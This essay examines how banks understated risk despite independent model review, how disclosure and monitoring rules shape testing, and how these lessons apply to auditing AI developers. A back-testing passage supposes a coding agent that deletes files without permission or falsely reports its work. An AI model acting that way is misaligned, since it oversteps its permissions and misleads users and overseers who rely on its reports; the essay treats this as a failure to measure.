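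Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practice. Recognizing bad practice may be especially difficult in AI, where researchers still disagree about how to test for many dangers. Capture is a concern in banking too, where firms with validators and auditors have still reported too little risk. An AI company that copied the banks' internal structure would lack an outside examiner unless a government supplied one, and the directors reading the auditors' reports would answer to shareholders who profit from an early release.

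## Banks that reported too little risk despite independent review

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase already had model reviewers who worked outside its trading units, much as the 2011 guidance recommended. That year the bank lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades, whose size earned a London trader the nickname "the London Whale", belonged to the bank's chief investment office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. A few months before the losses became public, the office had started using a new model that the reviewers had approved and that cut its reported risk in half.

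The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 20. At the 99% level, it would be one day in 100. VaR doesn't measure how much the bank might lose on those days. Banks use it to limit how much risk their traders take, and regulators have used it to decide how much capital banks must hold.

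### How the new model won approval

In January 2012 the investment office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Managers temporarily raised the limits instead of having the traders reduce their positions. They were waiting for the new model, which the traders wanted because they thought the old one overstated their risk. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the switch lowered the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million at the end of January. The portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value.

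The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model's developer worked for the investment office and had never built a VaR model before. Staff at the office pressed the review group to finish quickly, and the reviewers asked for only limited testing against past results. The reviewers noticed that staff were calculating the figure by hand in spreadsheets and called this "error prone", but they approved the model with a plan for the office to automate the work. The office never automated it, and the reviewers didn't check whether it had.

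One of the spreadsheets mistakenly measured rate movements by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%, when the correct answer was 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%. Every movement looked half as large as it was, which made the portfolio look much safer. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) called spreadsheet errors a very common problem. If this one had instead doubled the reported risk, the traders would probably have found it within days.

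In May the bank disclosed the losses and went back to the old model. It also corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67 million it had reported to investors to $129 million. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation", according to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*. Sloppy implementation explains the wrong formula, but not why the reviewers approved a process they had called error prone.

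### Incentives, competence and influence

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the review group as independent, which was true in the sense that its members neither built the model nor traded with it. That independence alone was not enough under the 2011 guidance, which made effective challenge depend on incentives, competence and influence.

The reviewers had little incentive to reject the model, because colleagues were waiting for it and a rejection would have meant an argument with a profitable part of the bank. Some of the staff involved also lacked experience. The developer was new to this kind of model, and the investment office's chief risk officer, appointed early in 2012, was still learning the job as the traders built up their position.

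Influence was probably the weakest of the three. The reviewers documented a real fault, but nothing changed because nobody made the office act on it. Some of the office's risk managers told the task force that they didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and its risk committee seldom met. The Senate subcommittee also criticized the OCC for not following up on the reports it received of the broken limits.

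Much of this account comes from the bank's review of itself. In Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013), Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that hiring outside law firms did not remove bias if JPMorgan employees directed the review. He was particularly skeptical of the conclusion that the bank's practices had met the standard required of directors. His doubts on that point seem reasonable, but the admissions about the model are easier to believe because they embarrassed the bank.

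### Back-testing and the penalty for a bad forecast

To study how often banks understate their risk, researchers can back-test the VaR figures of many banks, since one scandal can't establish the frequency. Banks record trading gains and losses every day, so anyone with the records can count the days on which a bank lost more than its VaR. Each such day is called an exception, or breach.

Regulators built the same count into the capital rules. Under the market-risk rules that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced in 1996, a bank converted its 99% VaR to a ten-day figure and multiplied it by at least 3 to get its capital requirement. The multiplier rose with the number of breaches over the past year:

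| Breaches in the past year | Zone | Multiplier | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.0 | No special scrutiny |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | The bank must show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.0 | Supervisors presume the model is inaccurate and can suspend its use |

A bank with an accurate model should have about 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days, and it has about a one-in-ten chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. If a bank reports a VaR that is 20% too low, and its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will lose more than its VaR on about 3.1% of days instead of 1%, or nearly eight times a year. Its chance of staying in the green zone is then only about one in ten. The test would therefore catch most underreporting of this size, but it needs a year of data.

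The financial penalty for understating VaR is weak. A bank with a true one-day VaR of $50 million has a ten-day VaR of about $158 million and, at the usual multiplier of 3, must hold $474 million in capital. If it reports $40 million instead, it holds $379 million, or $95 million less. If it then has ten breaches and the multiplier rises to 4, it must hold $506 million, only $32 million more than if it had reported honestly. A bank that understated its VaR by a quarter would, at the highest multiplier, hold the same capital as an honest bank in the green zone. Any real deterrent must therefore come from the added scrutiny or the threat of losing permission to use the model.

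### Banks with less capital had more breaches

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used these counts in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* to test whether banks understate risk when they most need the savings. They collected 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average 0.63 breaches per quarter. The average for the whole period was close to this, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The models overstated risk in ordinary years and greatly understated it during the financial crisis.

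This alone isn't evidence of dishonesty, since almost everyone underestimated the crisis. The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself at other times, and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (its owners' money, as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during the quarter, a large increase relative to the average of 0.54. The researchers roughly estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. For the average bank in the 2008 data, whose trading capital requirement was $1.67 billion, a 20% reduction in that requirement would be about $330 million.

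Taking more risk should not by itself cause more breaches, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still lose more than that on only one day in 100. More breaches mean that the forecast was too low for the risk the bank took.

But a low forecast could be an honest mistake. Perhaps the banks least prepared for the crisis had both the worst models and the biggest equity losses. To address this, the researchers compared banks near the boundary between the green and yellow zones, whose models are probably about equally good. A bank with three breaches in the past three quarters can expect to stay green if it is careful, so it has a strong reason not to risk more breaches. A bank with four will probably land in the yellow zone and face extra scrutiny whatever it does, so it has less to lose from a low forecast.

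Banks with three or fewer recent breaches averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. In a narrower comparison, banks with two or three recent breaches averaged 0.50 and those with four to seven averaged 2.48. Low equity was also associated with a larger increase in breaches among the banks with four or more recent breaches than among those with three or fewer, although in the full sample that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

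The jump is large, but only 24 of the observations were in the yellow group. Breaches also tend to cluster, because one turbulent quarter often follows another, so some of the banks with four breaches may have been in worse trouble than those with three. The main result held when the researchers controlled for past breaches. The evidence for deliberate understatement is therefore good, but the boundary comparison is less conclusive than the size of the jump suggests.

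Other patterns in the data fit deliberate understatement. The effect of low equity was concentrated in banks with large trading businesses, which had more capital to save. It was almost twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5%, when raising money from investors is harder. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity went with 4.35 extra breaches, compared with about one at other times. Banks with low equity reported VaR that followed recent market volatility less closely, so they may have been choosing convenient assumptions about how much prices would move.

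The banks underreported risk mainly in the most stressful quarters. A supervisor who checked the same banks in 2005 would have found very little wrong and might have concluded that their controls worked.

### Different estimates for the same loan

Back-testing works less well for loans, because defaults are rarer than trading losses and take longer to appear. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares banks without waiting for defaults. It uses syndicated loans, which are large loans shared by several banks. US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower will default, and these estimates should be similar because the borrower is the same.

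Plosser and Santos studied risk estimates from 15 very large banks, covering 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. Some banks were consistently above the median and others consistently below it, and those below tended to have less capital. The gap in estimated default probability between a low-capital and a high-capital bank was as much as one percentage point, which is large given that the median estimate across the loans was 0.7%.

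It could raise the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%. A bank with a ratio of 9% could report 12% without raising money or making safer loans.

A bank with little capital might instead be more optimistic by nature. Plosser and Santos tested this by comparing each bank with itself over time, and a bank still gave lower risk estimates when it had less capital. The bias was also larger for big loans, for risky borrowers and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The most telling evidence was that low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in their interest rates than high-capital banks' estimates did. If low-capital banks had believed their estimates, they should have used them to price loans, so this suggests that they were pricing loans on information they had left out of their reports.

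The comparison can't show which bank was right, since the median only reflects other banks' opinions. The median was also often based on very few estimates, because an average of only 2.4 banks per loan reported in this detail. If all of them were too optimistic, the method would miss it. Some of the banks were still in a trial period and not yet using the estimates to set their capital. That probably makes the results more worrying, unless those banks were practicing for the coming rules.

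Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German loans to examine whose risk estimates were right. German banks moved their loans onto internal models in stages, so for a time a company could have one loan under an internal model and another still under the standard rules. According to Plosser and Santos, banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under internal models, yet those loans defaulted more often. This is stronger evidence than disagreement between banks, because the defaults showed that the lower estimates were wrong.

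### Penalties that don't pay for honesty

A bank that underreports its risk is certain to save capital immediately, while any penalty comes later, if at all. By then the bank may have recovered, or the market may have calmed down, leaving no sign of the underreporting. In *Banks’ Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) calculated how large the penalty must be to deter this.

In the simplest version of the model, a bank's investment fails with probability ω. The bank knows ω, but the regulator sees only the bank's report, ω′. The bank must hold capital K(ω′), which is lower when it reports less risk. If the investment fails, it also pays a penalty T(ω′), which is higher when it has reported less risk. The bank's payoff is

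1 − K(ω′) − ωT(ω′)

The bank will report honestly only if a slightly lower report would save no more capital than it adds in expected penalties. At the true value this gives

K′(ω) = −ωT′(ω)

where the marks after K and T stand for their rates of change. Suppose the true chance of failure is 5%. If a slightly lower report saves the bank $1 million in capital, the penalty for failure must rise by $20 million, because the bank will pay it only one time in 20. If the true chance is 1%, the penalty must rise by $100 million. The rarer the bad outcome, the larger the penalty needed to make honesty worthwhile. A bank that is averse to risk would need a different schedule, so the right penalty varies between banks.

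Sizova compared this with records of 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, including announcements that they had revised their models. Banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that would require more capital. After US regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, US banks reported about 35% less risk and underreported it 50% more. Sizova concluded that the penalties were too weak to make banks improve their models.

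The finding about model switches is fragile. In an earlier draft with 19 banks and data to 2016, Sizova (2021) found that banks were slightly more likely to switch to stricter models. The result on the 2013 rule change has the same direction in both drafts. Sizova warns that newer Basel rules halve the maximum addition to the multiplier, from 1 to 0.5. But they also halve the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty is still a third of the normal requirement.

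### Whether the validators helped

The banks generally had validators throughout, so these studies can show that banks understated risk despite review, but not how much more they might have understated it without review. A 20% understatement could be what remained after validators had prevented a 50% one. Begley and colleagues also found that the average number of breaches over the whole period was slightly below what an accurate model would produce, which doesn't suggest that the banks' controls were useless.

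Sizova's analysis suggests that better supervision can reduce the underreporting of risk. The finance economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that US banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and a lower risk of extreme losses. Their study measured how much risk the banks took, not how honestly they reported it, and the link may exist because cautious banks choose to have strong risk departments. Still, their finding is a good reason not to conclude from the London Whale that independent reviewers make no difference.

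After its losses, JPMorgan kept and strengthened its review group. Cavanagh said the bank had reviewed all its VaR models, tightened how it approved and implemented them, and added outside experts to its risk committee. The bank evidently thought the reviewers had needed more power.

The banks in these studies also had an unusually direct incentive to underestimate risk, since a lower estimate immediately reduced the capital they had to hold. A bank has much less reason to bias a model that detects stolen credit cards, because it pays for every fraud the model misses. Similarly, AI developers have more reason to bias tests of dangerous abilities than tests of performance.

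### What an AI developer could back-test

Back-testing requires a numerical forecast, frequent outcomes, and someone who can count them. AI developers could meet these conditions for common failures. Suppose a company predicts that its coding agent will delete files without permission in no more than one session in 10,000. Over a million sessions, that means at most about 100 cases. If an outside auditor finds 150, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because random variation would typically change the count by only about 10. The auditor could repeat the count every month and publish it next to the forecast.

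The count would be harder to trust than a bank's, because a trading loss appears in the accounts even if nobody looks for it. Users may never notice that an agent deleted a file or gave a false account of its work, and the developer usually holds the only complete records. The developer could also dispute what counts as "without permission", and such definitions can matter a great deal, as they did for the Epic sepsis model. Developers update their models often, so a forecast for one version may be out of date before there are enough failures to test it.

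Back-testing is close to useless for rare disasters. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe, when the true chance is one in 100. There is still about a 90% chance that nothing will happen in ten years, in which case the developer's record would not reveal that it had understated the risk tenfold. Under Sizova's formula, a penalty paid only after such a rare event would also have to be enormous to change the developer's behavior, and the company might not survive to pay it.

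When a developer reports that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no later event to check the report against. A comparison like the one made with the syndicated loan data could partly substitute. Several testers could each estimate how often the same model would succeed at a dangerous task. If the developer's estimates were consistently the lowest, and especially if they fell further below the others when a release was urgent, regulators would have good reason to ask why. This would require several testers with enough access to do the work properly.

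Comparing testers' estimates would not work if the testers copied one another. Plosser and Santos warn that when regulators compare banks' estimates, each bank may report what it expects the others to report instead of what it believes. AI evaluators could do the same if they saw the developer's number first, so they would need to submit their estimates before seeing anyone else's.

Outsiders can sometimes prove a developer's low estimate wrong after release by getting better performance from the model, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's o3. A regulator could ask developers to state the highest score they think anyone will achieve within a year, then count how often outsiders exceed it. But this count would include only the underestimates that somebody had the skill, access and money to expose.

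## Whether forcing disclosure makes firms test less

If buyers always treated silence as bad news, companies would publish nearly all their test results without any law. Grossman set out this argument in 1981 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*. Economists call the process unraveling, because the best firms disclose first and the others follow.

Suppose many companies sell models for inspecting welds, and each has tested its model in dim light. A third of the models are worth $90,000 to a buyer with a dim factory, a third $45,000 and a third $30,000. Buyers can't tell them apart without the test results. If every company kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $55,000. The companies with the best models would do better by publishing their results and charging $90,000. Buyers would then pay the silent companies only $37,500, the average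 of the other two kinds, so the middle companies would publish too and charge $45,000. Only the companies with the worst models would still be silent, and buyers would know those models were worth $30,000.

The argument assumes that every company has a test result, that buyers know this, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a company doesn't disclose its result. It also assumes that companies can prove their results cheaply.

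### Why companies can still stay silent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back facts that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Economists usually take from this paper the explanation that outsiders don't know whether the manager has anything to disclose.

In the weld example, suppose only half the companies have run the test, and buyers can't tell which. The tested companies with the best models still publish. The silent companies include all the untested ones, whose models are worth $55,000 on average, so buyers will pay $48,000 for a silent company's model. A tested company with a $45,000 model therefore earns more by keeping quiet, and one with a $30,000 model gains even more. If 90% of companies had tested, buyers would pay only $36,250 for a silent company's model. Tested companies with middling models would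 then publish, but those with the worst models would still gain by pretending not to have tested.

Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has information. A public record that a test took place could therefore lead a firm to publish the result even if it didn't have to.

Buyers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could choose whether to show private information to another. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many uninformed players weren't suspicious enough when they were shown nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld depended on how they expected the others to react, and on average their expectations were right.

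Buyers of AI models probably get little of that feedback, since they rarely find out what a silent developer's tests showed. But a large company with its own technical staff may be harder to fool than a player in an experiment.

### What a duty to publish does to testing

A law requiring firms to publish whatever they find can lead them to test less, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause, and the cost varies between firms. A firm that must publish a bad result has less reason to pay for the test.

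Suppose the dim-light test costs less than $14,000 for half the weld companies and more for the rest. When publication is voluntary, a company that tests has a one-in-three chance of a result that lets it charge $90,000. Otherwise it withholds the result and charges $48,000, so it earns $62,000 on average before paying for the test. An untested company earns $48,000, so the test is worth $14,000, and the half that can run it for less do so.

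Under a duty to publish, a tested company earns $90,000, $45,000 or $30,000, which averages $55,000. An untested company also earns $55,000, because buyers know it isn't hiding anything. The test no longer raises a company's expected income, so no company will pay for it. Without the duty, testing raised expected income by $14,000, half from the chance to hide a bad result and half from avoiding buyers' suspicion of silent companies.

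In this example, one company in six publishes an excellent result when disclosure is voluntary, but buyers learn nothing about any model when disclosure is mandatory. A public record of which companies had tested would have the same effect as mandatory disclosure here, because tested companies could no longer pass as untested ones.

The weld example exaggerates the problem. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing still has some value to a firm under mandatory disclosure, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price. But firms still generally test too little, because they don't receive all the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Letting firms hide bad results gives them more reason to test, but it is a crude way to make up the difference.

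Either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure warns buyers about bad products and stops them from unfairly suspecting untested ones. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, and therefore to more favorable results being published. The two economists found no simple way to tell which is better in a given case.

The case for voluntary disclosure seems weaker for stress tests, because the extra results that reach the public are all favorable. A hospital worried about missed sepsis cases gains little from those. The model also leaves out repairs. A developer can often fix a fault it finds, so it has a reason to test under either rule, and the public can benefit from a test even if it never hears about it.

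Legal liability changes the result in some cases. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules work equally well. If buyers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, and lose compensation when they are careless, the firm has a reason to publish bad results. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, the original problem remains. Strict liability would work less well for a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay.

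### A bank that prefers to know less

Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, examined a similar problem in banking, where a regulator uses a bank's own risk models to decide what the bank may do. They asked whether the regulator should inspect every model a bank has, even if inspection cost nothing. The evidence that banks understate their risk seems to be a reason to do so.

In their main example, a bank owes its lenders $1. It has $1 in cash and some other assets, and it can spend the cash on a project that will pay either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely situations, or states, and at first nobody knows which is the real one.

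| State | Chance of success | Other assets ($) | Project's net value ($) | Loss shifted to lenders ($) | Owners' gain from investing ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.00 | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |

In state 2, the project costs $1 and pays $0.80 on average, so it loses $0.20. But it fails 60% of the time, and then the lenders get only the other assets, worth $0.30, and lose $0.70. This shifts an average of $0.42 of losses to the lenders, so the owners gain $0.22 on average from a project that loses money overall.

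The regulator cares about total surplus, the combined gain of owners and lenders, and wants the bank to invest only in state 4. The owners want it to invest in states 2 and 4.

The bank can build a precise risk model, which identifies the state, or a vague one, which shows only whether the state is state 1. The regulator can make the bank reveal its models but can't tell it which ones to build. Without any model, the regulator would refuse permission, because the project loses $0.15 on average across the four states.

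Suppose the regulator sees everything. If the bank builds the precise model, it gets permission only in state 4, which occurs a quarter of the time, so the owners gain 0.60 ÷ 4 = $0.15 on average. If it builds only the vague model, then in states 2, 3 and 4 the regulator knows only that the project isn't in state 1. The project's average value across those three states is slightly positive, so the regulator approves it and the bank invests in all three. The owners then gain (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.60) ÷ 4 = $0.185 on average. The bank therefore chooses the vague model, and surplus is only (−0.20 − 0.20 + 0.60) ÷ 4 = $0.05.

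If the regulator doesn't look for hidden models, the bank shows it the vague model and keeps the precise one. The bank gets permission to invest in states 2, 3 and 4 but doesn't invest in state 3, where its owners would lose money. The owners gain $0.205 and surplus rises to $0.10. Both sides are better off because the precise model lets the bank avoid one bad investment.

If the bank owes only $0.80, the owners can shift less of the loss to lenders. Investing then gains them $0.10 in state 2 and costs them $0.20 in state 3. The owners get $0.15 with the precise model and $0.125 with the vague one, even when the regulator sees everything.

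| Debt | Regulator sees | Models the bank builds | Invests in states | Owners' average gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Everything | Vague | 2, 3, 4 | $0.185 | $0.05 |
| $1.00 | What the bank shows | Both | 2, 4 | $0.205 | $0.10 |
| $0.80 | Everything | Precise | 4 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| $0.80 | What the bank shows | Both | 2, 4 | $0.175 | $0.10 |

Full monitoring reduces surplus for the bank with more debt and increases it for the bank with less.

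### When partial monitoring is best

A regulator can also check only some of the time. Suppose it discovers the precise model with probability q. For the bank that owes $1, building that model earns the owners $0.205 if the regulator misses it and $0.15 if the regulator finds it, an average of 0.205 − 0.055q. This is at least as much as the $0.185 from the vague model if q is at most about 36%. At that rate the bank still learns the exact state, and surplus is about $0.118, higher than with full monitoring or none.

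Leitner and Yilmaz measure the bank's private gain from information as the loss that the information helps the owners avoid, divided by the profit they would give up if the regulator saw it. For the bank with more debt, this ratio is 0.08 ÷ 0.22, or 36%, so it stops building the precise model if monitoring raises the chance of discovery above 36%. For the bank with less debt, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.10, or 2, so it will build the precise model even if discovery is certain.

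Their general result is that full monitoring is best when a bank's private gain from information is very high or very low, and partial monitoring can be best in between. A bank with a very high gain will gather information even when fully monitored, so the regulator may as well see everything. A bank with a very low gain will keep gathering information only if the regulator almost never looks, which leaves the regulator seeing very little of what the bank knows. The regulator may do better by monitoring fully and accepting that the bank will know less.

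The original example can't show the low end, because even no monitoring beats full monitoring there. Changing states 1 and 3 for the bank that owes $1 makes it possible. In state 1, the chance of success becomes 35% and the other assets become worthless, so the project loses $0.30 but the owners gain $0.35. In state 3, the other assets become worth $0.70, so investing costs the owners only $0.02. Without monitoring, the bank now uses its precise model to invest in states 1, 2 and 4, and surplus is $0.025. The regulator can check up to 9% of the time before the bank returns to the vague model, and checking that often raises surplus to about $0.036. Full monitoring makes the bank return to the vague model but raises surplus to $0.05.

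These results depend on which models a bank can build. Leitner and Yilmaz assume that a model can't group good and bad states together while leaving out those in between. If the bank in the original example could build a model that grouped states 2 and 4, it could show the regulator that model and invest exactly where the owners wanted. Full monitoring would then neither help nor do harm.

### What this could mean for AI developers

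Leitner and Yilmaz suggest that their reasoning could apply outside banking, for example to a drug company studying side effects. Whether it applies to an AI developer depends on why the developer runs stress tests. A developer that needs them to build a good product will keep running them even if it must disclose the results, but one that runs them only to satisfy outsiders may stop.

If forced to disclose its results, the same company might keep testing whether its coding agent deletes files, because customers would leave if it did, but stop testing whether the model helps people make weapons, because most of the harm would fall on others. Interviews with developers revealed commercial motives that make this plausible, but neither economic model shows how many developers would respond this way, or how strongly.

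A developer that wanted to know less could keep testing but, like the bank, choose a vaguer test, such as an easy set of questions on which a moderately dangerous model and a very dangerous one get the same score. It could then publish every result.

Punishing companies for what they knew could also discourage testing. Leitner and Yilmaz compare a penalty for any failed project with a penalty only for projects the bank knew were bad. Penalizing every failure makes bad projects less attractive and encourages the bank to learn more, though it may also deter the bank from some good projects. Penalizing only known bad projects avoids that problem but can lead the bank to learn less, because its own models can be used as evidence against it. A law that punished AI developers only for dangers they had already found would also risk discouraging them from testing.

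### Ways to protect testing

One reply is that the regulator could require the tests as well as the disclosure. This drops the assumption that the regulator can't choose which models the bank builds. If it could require the precise model in the original example, surplus would be $0.15, the highest possible. Polinsky and Shavell likewise say that a government that could perfectly control how much firms learned should make them disclose what they found.

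In practice, regulators don't know enough to do this perfectly. The same economists cite US rules that require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not longer, and needn't test how toxic the smoke is.

Some AI laws already require certain tests. A fixed list of tests can cover known dangers, but stress tests are also meant to find failures that nobody thought to list. And a developer can run a required test with so little effort that it finds nothing.

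Letting outsiders run the tests removes the assumption that only the bank can produce information. Suppose an outside appraiser publishes whether the bank's other assets are worth $0.30 or at least $0.80. If they are worth $0.30, the state is 1 or 2 and the regulator refuses permission. Otherwise the state is 3 or 4. The bank that owes $1 can no longer profit from hiding state 2, and it wants to avoid state 3. It therefore builds the precise model even under full monitoring, because its owners then get $0.15 instead of $0.13. Surplus rises from $0.05 to $0.15.

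The appraiser in this example makes it less profitable for the bank to stay ignorant, but doesn't replace the bank's own testing. Leitner and Yilmaz find more generally that banks learn more when public models improve, although the regulator may then need to monitor either more or less. This is a good argument for giving outside testers access to AI models, even when their tests are worse than the developer's. Testers would need that access before release to influence the developer's pre-release testing.

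Another way to keep companies testing is to protect those that report bad results. Leitner and Yilmaz assume that the regulator can't promise to approve a project it knows is bad. If it could, the bank would have less to fear from finding out that a project is bad. In the original example, a fully monitored bank would build the precise model if the regulator promised to approve at least 64% of projects in state 2. Surplus would be about $0.118, the same as with the best partial monitoring.

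Such a promise would be hard to keep, and for a seriously dangerous AI model it would be reckless. A government could instead promise not to fine a developer for a fault it reported promptly, while keeping the power to stop the release. That would reduce developers' fear of punishment, but a company that mainly feared delay would still have a reason not to look for faults.

Protecting employees who report hidden results changes none of the model's assumptions; it only makes the regulator more likely to find out. On its own, this protection could therefore discourage some testing, just as closer monitoring can. It works better alongside a duty to test, because employees can then also report that the company never ran a required test.

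## Two remedies tried outside AI: assigned inspectors and registered trials

Requiring companies to test does little good if they can hire a lenient tester or leave out the results they dislike. People in other fields have tried to prevent both. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed how the auditors measuring factories' pollution were chosen and who paid them. In medicine, governments and journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

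### How factories in Gujarat hired their auditors

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

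An auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work from plants that wanted a good report, even under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

### The experiment

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator took 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, which were all the plants there that had to hire private audit firms. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

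1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements, or back-checks, of a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

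Each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check, so an auditor who invented readings for ten plants had about an 11% chance that none of those plants would be back-checked.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The approximate results for all pollutants were:

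| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had also tended to report readings that were legal but not suspiciously good. They reported that 73% of plants emitted smoke particles at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

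Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, while back-checks put 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants put less pollution into their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised that group's average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference between the groups shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

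The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. More honest audits changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

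### What each part contributed

The experiment can't show which part of the package worked, because every plant in the new system got all of it. The researchers thought the parts depended on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and a plant could still look for a lenient auditor if auditors weren't assigned at random.

There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The timing suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump. Auditors in the old system also seemed to report more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants.

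The results are good evidence for the whole package, but they give little evidence on whether a cheaper version would work, such as paying auditors from a pool while companies still choose them. They also cover only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

The new system also did little to reduce missing audits. Each year about 30% of plants in both groups filed no report, although the regulator could close them for it. Some of these plants had shut down or disputed that they needed an audit, but the researchers found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were less likely to file.

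### A common fund for AI evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 developers' system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside testers took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate, as Epoch AI did when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something close to the first half of the Gujarat package. The leading AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they spend on data centers and other capital for general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for a large company. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

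The proposal doesn't include routine back-checks or pay for accuracy. Without them, an assessor who did little work would get the same fee as one who worked hard.

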